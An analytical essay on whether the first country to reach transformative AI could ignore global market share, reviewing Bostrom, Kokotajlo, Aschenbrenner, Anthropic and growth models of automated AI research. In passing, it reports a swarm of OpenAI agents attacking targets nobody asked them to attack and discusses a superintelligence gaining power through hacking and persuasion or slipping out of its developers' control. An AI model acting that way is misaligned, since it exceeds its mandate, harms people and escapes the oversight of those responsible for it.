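# The argument that reaching transformative AI first makes global market share irrelevant

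## What the argument claims and the four premises it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence and national security hold that whoever first builds AI able to improve itself will pull so far ahead that little else will matter, including global market share in chips, cloud services and models. The claim concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A government that accepts the claim has reason to keep its best chips at home and fund the most advanced systems, while one that rejects it will want foreigners to buy and depend on its technology. Both views exist in Washington. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", while the White House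 adviser Sriram Krishnan, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, says that "the metric is market share".

### Two countries

In a hypothetical case, country A is the first to automate AI research, so that AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who improve AI. A serves 10% of world AI use. Country B serves 70%, and its best systems trail A's by six months. The argument claims that B's 70% would be irrelevant, which requires four premises to be true.

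A share that large gives B money to spend on chips and research, and customers' daily use shows B where its systems fail. Banks, hospitals and ministries abroad that run on B's systems have a reason to stay on good terms with B, and some of the countries that buy from B may make things that A cannot do without. For these advantages not to matter, A has to get so far ahead, so quickly, that B's money and data no longer help B catch up. A then has to turn its lead into power that B's foreign ties cannot offset, and it has to manage without the countries that side with B.

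### Terms

Market share is a country's or firm's part of world AI use or sales. People measure it in chips, cloud services, models or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and who leads can depend on the measure. If B's models run on A's chips, B leads in tokens and A leads in chips. The installed base is the set of users, firms and governments already running a supplier's chips, clouds or models. The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not, so A could hold the frontier with a system that has no customers. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI.

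Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because each improvement speeds up the next.

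Two terms describe the advantage that the first to reach transformative AI would supposedly gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument at length, coined "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the notion is relative, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines an economic counterpart as a lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer catch up.

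The word "lead" needs the most care, because one can measure a lead in months or in capability, and the two can change differently. Suppose countries A and B each have systems that double in capability once a year until the country automates its research, and once a month afterwards. On the day A automates, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as B's. Six months later B automates too. B is still six months behind, but A's systems have doubled six times and are 64 times as capable as B's. The numbers are invented, but a milder version of this effect occurs whenever progress speeds up. When progress slows, a leader can stay a full year ahead but have only a small lead in capability.

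Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's central doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concerns the capability gap. They argue that proponents of racing seem to picture some level of AI that dominates every lower level, including the one just below it. Very advanced AI might well dominate a rival that has today's systems but fail to dominate a rival one step behind. On their numbers, dominance could require a system at level 30 against a rival stuck at level 15. A developer could therefore be first without being far enough ahead to dominate.

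### The four premises

To reach the conclusion that B's share is worth nothing, a proponent needs four things:

1. Takeoff: automated research turns a small lead into a large one.
2. Durability: copying, theft and sabotage do not close the lead in time.
3. Conversion: the leader turns capability into economic or military power before rivals can respond.
4. Independence: none of this needs customers or partners abroad.

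Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found a similar chain in the writings of people they group under a "dominance doctrine". In that chain, automated research produces a lead that nobody can close, the lead produces a decisive strategic advantage, and the advantage lets its holder neutralise opponents. The chain has no separate step for independence.

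The argument for takeoff is that human researchers now limit the pace of AI progress. Once AI systems do the research, the pace depends on how good those systems are, so the country with the better system also improves faster. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the resulting strategy as building the first self-improving AGI and hoping that it improves fast enough to eclipse rivals who may be only slightly behind. The main doubt is whether each step of progress makes the next one harder. If AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it, the acceleration dies away and A's systems stay about 1.4 times as capable as B's.

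The argument depends heavily on this premise, as Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* illustrates with the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is like electricity in this respect, A gains little by being first. Takeoff need not be sudden, though. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that gradual progress could also end in domination. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concedes that a key step of the original argument was flawed and offers an improved version. Even the "soft" takeoff described there is fast by ordinary standards, roughly like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

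Durability depends on what B does during its six months. B can steal A's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers in 2025 generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. The top level means withstanding the best operations of a well-resourced state, and they doubt that any quick fix could close that gap within a few months. B can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A can prevent this by keeping its best system to itself, but it then gives up whatever the system would have earned. And if B believes that A is about to become unbeatable, it has a strong motive to sabotage or bomb A's data centres.

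A's lead has to last only as long as A needs to turn its capability into power. If that takes three weeks, B's spies hardly matter, but if it takes three years, a six-month lead helps little unless A can extend it.

Proponents of conversion expect AI to automate most labour, which would bring economic and technological superiority and then military superiority. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons these proponents have in mind, including missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and coordinated drone swarms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power". He takes his company's Mythos Preview model, which could disrupt cybersecurity worldwide, as proof that AI models are already tools of national strategic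 importance. The model is good evidence that frontier AI can matter to a state, but much weaker evidence that one country could use it to overpower another.

Sceptics point to the obstacles between building an advanced AI system and subduing a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. Those wars show how hard it is to install a government without unacceptable losses, but the argument only requires A to become so strong that B's customers give B no advantage.

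Turning an AI lead into wealth also depends on how widely a country can use its AI. Sytsma separates the quality of a country's AI from its deployment, the extent to which AI does productive work across the economy, and output in the RAND model depends on the two multiplied together. A could own the best system in the world and still produce less than B if it lacks the data centres to run that system widely. However, A could deploy AI widely at home while having only a small share of world sales.

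On the customer side, independence requires that A can pay for its research without selling much abroad and doesn't need data from foreign users. Sytsma's model shows how this could fail. Deployment can generate learning that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware, so a country can reach a decisive economic advantage without an intelligence explosion. If foreign sales add to that learning and income as home use does, B's 70% market share could let it overtake A.

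On the supply side, A must have or be able to get the chips, chipmaking machines and energy that automated research consumes. Amadori and colleagues report the conjecture that AI would relieve such shortages, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. AI can design chips inside a data centre, but producing them requires factories and machines. If those are in countries that side with B, A's lead depends on those countries' cooperation.

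A must also keep control of what it builds, because A gains nothing from a lead in systems that no longer obey it. Amadori and colleagues treat confidence that control can be kept as central to the dominance doctrine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely, which would leave no country with a decisive advantage. Someone can accept all four premises and still think the race is too dangerous for A to run.

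### Three conclusions of different strength

The strongest conclusion, that market share is worthless, needs all four premises to hold in full. If there is no takeoff, B can use its revenue to pay for catching up. If A's lead is not durable, B obtains A's systems and can sell them to the customers it already has. If conversion is slow, B has time to call on its partners. If A depends on those partners for chips, they can stop A themselves.

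The weaker claim, that market share matters less than the frontier, requires less of the premises. Takeoff, durability and conversion need to hold only far enough for A to gain more from a better system than from extra customers. Independence can fail where customers are concerned, because A may sell abroad precisely to pay for its research. The commentator Zvi (2025) takes this weaker position in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, an attack on the decision to scrap American limits on chip exports, although the piece also says that the race is to superintelligence and that the reason to win it is "not market share". Zvi grants that share helps to fund AI development in the meantime, and that if superintelligence is not near, share is worth wanting as it would be for any ordinary technology. Zvi also wants allies to use American software as widely as possible, but objects to selling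 chips because the buyer ends up with the compute. Some kinds of market share therefore reduce the leader's lead and others do not.

A third conclusion, which grants that share is worth having, is that whoever has the better system can win share back later. This requires durability but no intelligence explosion or military advantage, since A's system must still be better when B's customers next choose. A also needs enough compute to serve them. The conclusion further assumes that switching is easy, which is not one of the four premises. Zvi thinks it is easy, because users can mostly swap one model for another and AI will make the remaining migration work easier. A government that has built its services on B's systems, or that distrusts A, may be slower to switch.

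### The opposing view and the evidence

Opponents reply that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, so rivals will soon have similar systems and whoever uses them most widely will have the advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) therefore proposes a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* warns that a country could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest, because much of the world would be running on its rival's chips, data centres and technical standards.

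Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. The books and essays that make the argument help identify its premises but don't help test them. Nobody has yet observed a country fully automating its AI research, so the evidence on takeoff and conversion is indirect.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Growth models of AI that does AI research; experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers | Research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it |
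| Durability | Measurements of how far followers trail; the history of earlier technological leads | Followers match each new system within months, even as progress speeds up |
| Conversion | War games and strategic analyses; history; cases from 2026 of capabilities that one or two laboratories held alone | Rivals adapt before the leader can build or use anything decisive |
| Independence | Supply-chain data; economic models of a leading and a following bloc | The leader cannot expand its compute without foreign suppliers or foreign revenue |
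| Cheap switching (for winning share back) | Market data on how fast users leave an established supplier | Users stay for years with a worse system |

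## The books and essays that make the argument

The argument was first about AI projects, not countries or markets. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. Later writers applied the argument to the United States and China. This raised questions that Bostrom could leave aside, such as who makes the chips and who buys the products.

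### Bostrom and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom's fifth chapter compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the second project trails the first. In the technology races he looks at, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

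His example of the middle case has a leader six months ahead of its follower, the same gap as between countries A and B. Each project needs nine months to get from roughly human-level AI to what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Each then needs three more months to reach strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. The leader gets there in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, won't reach the crossover until month 15, so its system still depends mostly on human engineers to improve it when the leader has a superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's blog summary of the chapter, a head start of months could give the leader time to deal with its competitors and establish a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world order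 with a single decision-maker at the top.

The example assumes that the last stretch is quick. Bostrom's reasons for expecting this are in the chapter before, where he writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill going into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve further. O comes mainly from people until the crossover, after which it rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate, with no explosion. The formula clarifies what the disagreement is about, but it doesn't give the value of R.

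Bostrom also argues for conversion. His sixth chapter lists abilities that would let a superintelligence gain power, including hacking, persuasion, technological research and making money. He discusses copying and espionage too, though a takeoff of a few months leaves rivals little time for either. He mostly assumes independence, presumably because a system that can earn money and persuade people does not need an established customer base.

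### Kokotajlo and the slower route

In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that domination does not require Bostrom's faster takeoffs. He was answering people who expected AI progress to be continuous and spread over many projects, with trade and theft evening out the differences, and who often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of such forecasts on a personal wiki, shows where Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree. Both expect AI to change the world before it reaches a critical level, both expect an intelligence explosion, and neither expects one project to leap suddenly ahead of everyone else. They differ on whether a single project could still turn a small lead into a massive one.

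Kokotajlo starts from military history. He writes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. He infers that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, to somewhere between three years and four months. A's six-month lead would then be enough if progress were at least 60 times as fast, but far too little if it were 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo himself equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but the speeds he assumes give only 5 to 50.

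The leader also has to keep its lead, and Kokotajlo expects it to do so by using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. He doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

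The mistake he later found is in this step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 60 secret ideas and its follower discovers 20 a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower discovers 200 a year, and the same 60 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 600. A leader that did all its own research would accumulate secret ideas faster as the pace rose, and so keep its lead in time. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, as in Kokotajlo's illustration, its lead in time would shrink dramatically. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably end up with a decisive advantage. How long a lead lasts therefore depends partly on how much of the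 world's AI research the leader does itself.

Replying to the original post, Christiano argued that a project that keeps its inventions to itself cannot trade them for other people's inventions or for the physical equipment it needs, so projects that trade would progress much faster. Another commenter suggested that a secretive project could still trade by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole AI economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project. For country A, tax revenue could replace income from foreign customers if its own economy is large enough, but it could not buy a machine that another country refuses to sell.

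### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He mainly contributes an account of how a technological lead converts into power, using the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

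He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a two- or three-year lead in AI would be worth at least as much as the coalition's 20 to 30 years, and a one-year lead would be worth somewhat more than 10. His calculation is much the same as Kokotajlo's, but for weapons instead of general technology. He thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

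But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a country whose AI has just designed a better missile still has to manufacture it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories and that the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy takes more than two and a half years to double and grows by about 14% in six months. That growth could give a decisive advantage to a country several years ahead, but it would do little for one that is six months ahead. A country with a short lead would have to rely on methods that need little manufacturing, and Aschenbrenner names three for this case: hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms aimed at its leaders, and biological weapons.

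He also claims that the advantage would hold against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop any missiles the enemy still fired. Each is imaginable, but the leading country would need all three to work together almost perfectly, since a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner describes how a disarming strike might happen but doesn't estimate how reliable it would be.

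Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about how long an American lead would last. He expected American algorithms to be as valuable as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he thought China could steal them easily, because the essential recipe might be explained in a one-hour call. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher, it could start a second intelligence explosion of its own. He therefore argued that the United States has to lock down its laboratories to keep its lead, and he spends much of the essay urging it to do so.

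His chapter on the contest with China never mentions market share. The closest it comes is a remark that the United States won't secure peace by building the best "AI girlfriend apps". He expects AI revenue to grow enormously in any case, so he has little reason to ask whether a leader could do without customers. He worries more about suppliers. Discussing a possible invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, he asks readers to imagine that in 1960 most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin.

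### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) is a useful test case because it covers both model capability and market share. Anthropic divides the contest between the United States and China into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability during the economic transition). It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract users at home and abroad. But it also writes that intelligence alone "is not sufficient", and it avoids describing the contest as a race with a finish line.

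The argument for takeoff and durability depends on compute. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, the laboratory's better models help build their successors, and its lead in compute becomes a lasting lead in AI. Anthropic argues that securing this lead requires the United States to stop Chinese laboratories from smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models, which it says is how they have stayed close. On conversion, Anthropic expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview. If a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent first, the Chinese state could have used it to find and exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool.

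That example fits a cyberattack well, since software needs no factory. It fits drones and other hardware less well.

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and leads by one to two years, and Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind and cheap enough to spread through much of the world on Huawei and Alibaba data centres, which gives Beijing influence over those markets. Anthropic thinks that faster adoption in China and wide use abroad could then outweigh the Chinese models' lower intelligence. Market share therefore matters a great deal when the lead is short, and a long lead tends to bring market share with it.

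The scenarios cannot show whether the lead or the market share matters more, because the two always change together. Anthropic describes no scenario in which the United States is two years ahead but has lost its foreign markets, which is the case the argument is about.

Anthropic recommends that the government promote exports and lock in American infrastructure abroad now, before the long lead exists. That would be less urgent if a better system could win customers back at any time. Anthropic also credits the lead in chips partly to firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and expects a strong lead to attract more partners, who then strengthen it. So it accepts a version of the first three premises and rejects independence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since export controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors.

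### Amodei's case for slowing down, and a critic

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei used the American lead to argue instead that companies should improve their models more slowly. He reported that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

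Companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because otherwise those projects would overtake them. A lead therefore gives its holder time to work on safety, which makes it valuable even if it never brings domination. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a two-year lead would leave room to delay for safety's sake, but a two-month lead would not.

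Amodei refuses to fall behind because, he writes, a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese projects would run risks with alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and, if they avoided those, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's reasoning "more asserted than demonstrated". He objects that Amodei never specifies what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country could have the best model while the other has the better robots, and drones need minerals, factories, trained units and a way to reach the battlefield.

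The criticism is fair to the passage. Aschenbrenner supplies many of the steps that Amodei leaves out, but he does not show that a country could complete them before its lead ran out. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant. A proponent can reply that the point of slowing down is to make such systems controllable, but the lead would have to be long enough to do that work.

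Writers disagree about whether the American lead over China is long enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, however, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, so he too treats coming second as unacceptable.

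Bauschard adds that a large American lead could provoke the attack it is meant to deter. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack Taiwan before their advantage became permanent. This would threaten both durability and independence, because the leader could lose its chip supply just as it needed more chips.

### Who says that market share is irrelevant

None of these works states outright that reaching transformative AI first makes global market share irrelevant. The closest statement comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said at a news event in September 2026 that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, "nothing else" includes market share. But his remark is about what happens once China has pulled away, and it leaves open how much market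 share matters while the two countries are close.

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner only imply that market share is irrelevant, by describing a victory in which customers play no part. Kokotajlo comes closer to arguing for this, because he considers what a leader loses by not selling its inventions and concludes that it could absorb that loss for several years.

| Author | Takeoff | Durability | Conversion | Independence | What follows for market share |
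|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Argues for it | Argues that a short takeoff leaves little time to catch up | Argues for it | Mostly assumes it | Irrelevant by implication |
| Kokotajlo | Assumes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution | Argues for it, then corrects the argument | Argues from military history | Argues that investors or taxes can replace sales | A leader can forgo sales for years |
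| Aschenbrenner | Argues for it | Makes it depend on better security | Argues for it at length | Assumes it for customers, worries about Taiwan | Irrelevant by implication |
| Anthropic | Argues from compute | Makes it depend on export controls and curbs on distillation | Argues briefly, mainly from cyberattacks | Rejects it | Worth winning, and partly a result of the lead |

These works show that a small lead could, without contradiction, grow during takeoff, last long enough and end in overwhelming power. Such reasoning can also expose errors, as it did when Kokotajlo separated a lead in ideas from a lead in time. It cannot establish how likely the whole sequence is. Kokotajlo estimated one part of it, putting the chance that even a soft takeoff would give a single project the means to dominate at 30% or more, but he did so before he found his mistake.

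If the four premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. But the premises are linked. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave rivals little time to steal the leader's models or prepare a defence, so someone who expects one has reason to be more confident about durability and conversion too. Much of the argument therefore depends on how quickly R in Bostrom's formula rises as AI improves, and estimating that requires data on AI research.

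## Growth models of AI that does AI research

Economists estimate how fast AI research gets harder by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of its output. Much of the recent work builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Only software could then improve, meaning everything about an AI system except its hardware, such as the training method, the data and the tools around the model. This case is interesting because a better algorithm can run on existing chips, while more chips require factories.

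### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. One AI researcher uses all the chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. By then the easiest ideas are gone. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

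If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. Taken literally, this version reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. The workforce doubles each time in both versions, so the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed grows by more or less than a factor of two.

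The general model has two quantities. S is the level of the software, measured by how much research a given stock of chips can do, and Q is all the research done so far. In many technologies, each doubling of Q has produced a roughly constant number of doublings of S. That number is r, the returns to research:

S = Q^r

A high r means that improvement stays easy, so r works in the opposite direction to Bostrom's R. As long as people do the research, Q grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, the research done each month is proportional to S. In suitable units:

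dQ/dt = S = Q^r

Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of research, Q^(r − 1). Since Q always increases, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
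| 1 | the same | 30 days each |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Even in the slow case, with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together. With r at 3, all the doublings together take less than three months. No real system can improve without limit, so r would have to fall at some point.

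### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because the same rule should apply to human research. The estimate is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. For image recognition, they use an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's other estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

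Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They first raise them to a range of about 1 to 4, because efficiency data mostly miss new abilities and the gains from better prompts and tools. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the supply of chips is fixed, because past researchers had more chips to work with every year. This second adjustment is large enough to change the predicted outcome from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

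Later estimates use the same ratio with other data. They include those of Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and of Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single r lets quantity replace quality. If it did, some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns. Efficiency returns depend on how fast AI gets cheaper at the research tasks it can already do, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Capability returns depend on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only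 people can do hold up the research. A fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and laboratory staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human research work and attributes a little under half of the trend to software, which gives a capability return of 3.45. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

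In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With that return, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, makes research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points and its engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. That is a 9% gain per point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high.

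This is an average, though, and the effect has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
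|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI software, with chips growing as in the past | none | about 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | AI software, with chips fixed | none | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency, mainly of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training algorithms | 1 | none |

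Most of the central values are close to 1, so a small error in either growth rate changes the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle.

### How a delay becomes a capability gap

If country B follows the same path as country A but T months later, and capability doubles every d months, A's systems are 2^(T/d) times as capable as B's. With a three-month delay, the ratio is 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, 2.8 if it doubles every two months and 8 if it doubles every month.

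But B still reaches each level three months after A. If A wants to use a particular system against B, it has three months before B has an equally good one. After that, A needs a better system to stay ahead, and it will have one only if progress continues. Once A reaches a ceiling, B reaches it three months later and the gap disappears.

Proponents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, expect that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. In the model, this is true only while r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.7, A's first doubling after automation takes a month, and B automates three months after A. If capability was doubling every six months until then, A is 1.4 times as capable as B when it automates. A is about five times as capable when B automates, but less than twice as capable ten months after A automated. A would have to use its advantage during the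 few months when the gap was widest. If r is 3, A reaches whatever ceiling there is while B still relies on human researchers.

The number of chips each country has matters much more in the slow case. In the simple model, a country with twice as many chips does research twice as fast and passes through every stage in half the time. With r at 0.7 and twice A's chips, B would complete its fifth doubling about two months before A despite starting three months late. If B paid for those chips with its foreign sales, it would have won the race because of its market share. With r at 3, A would finish the fifth doubling first even if B had twice as many chips.

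How long the gap lasts also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If progress became three times as fast, a six-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. That is a serious advantage, but far smaller than the decades-long leads that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner cite from military history.

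### Whether chips would limit the research

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If thinking and testing are complements, like drivers and lorries, a million extra AI researchers will soon run out of chips for their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can keep making up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the amount of research, however many AI researchers there are.

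Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted towards it. Their first estimate was 2.58, a value at which an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

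Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though chips became cheaper. This calculation puts the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

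So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

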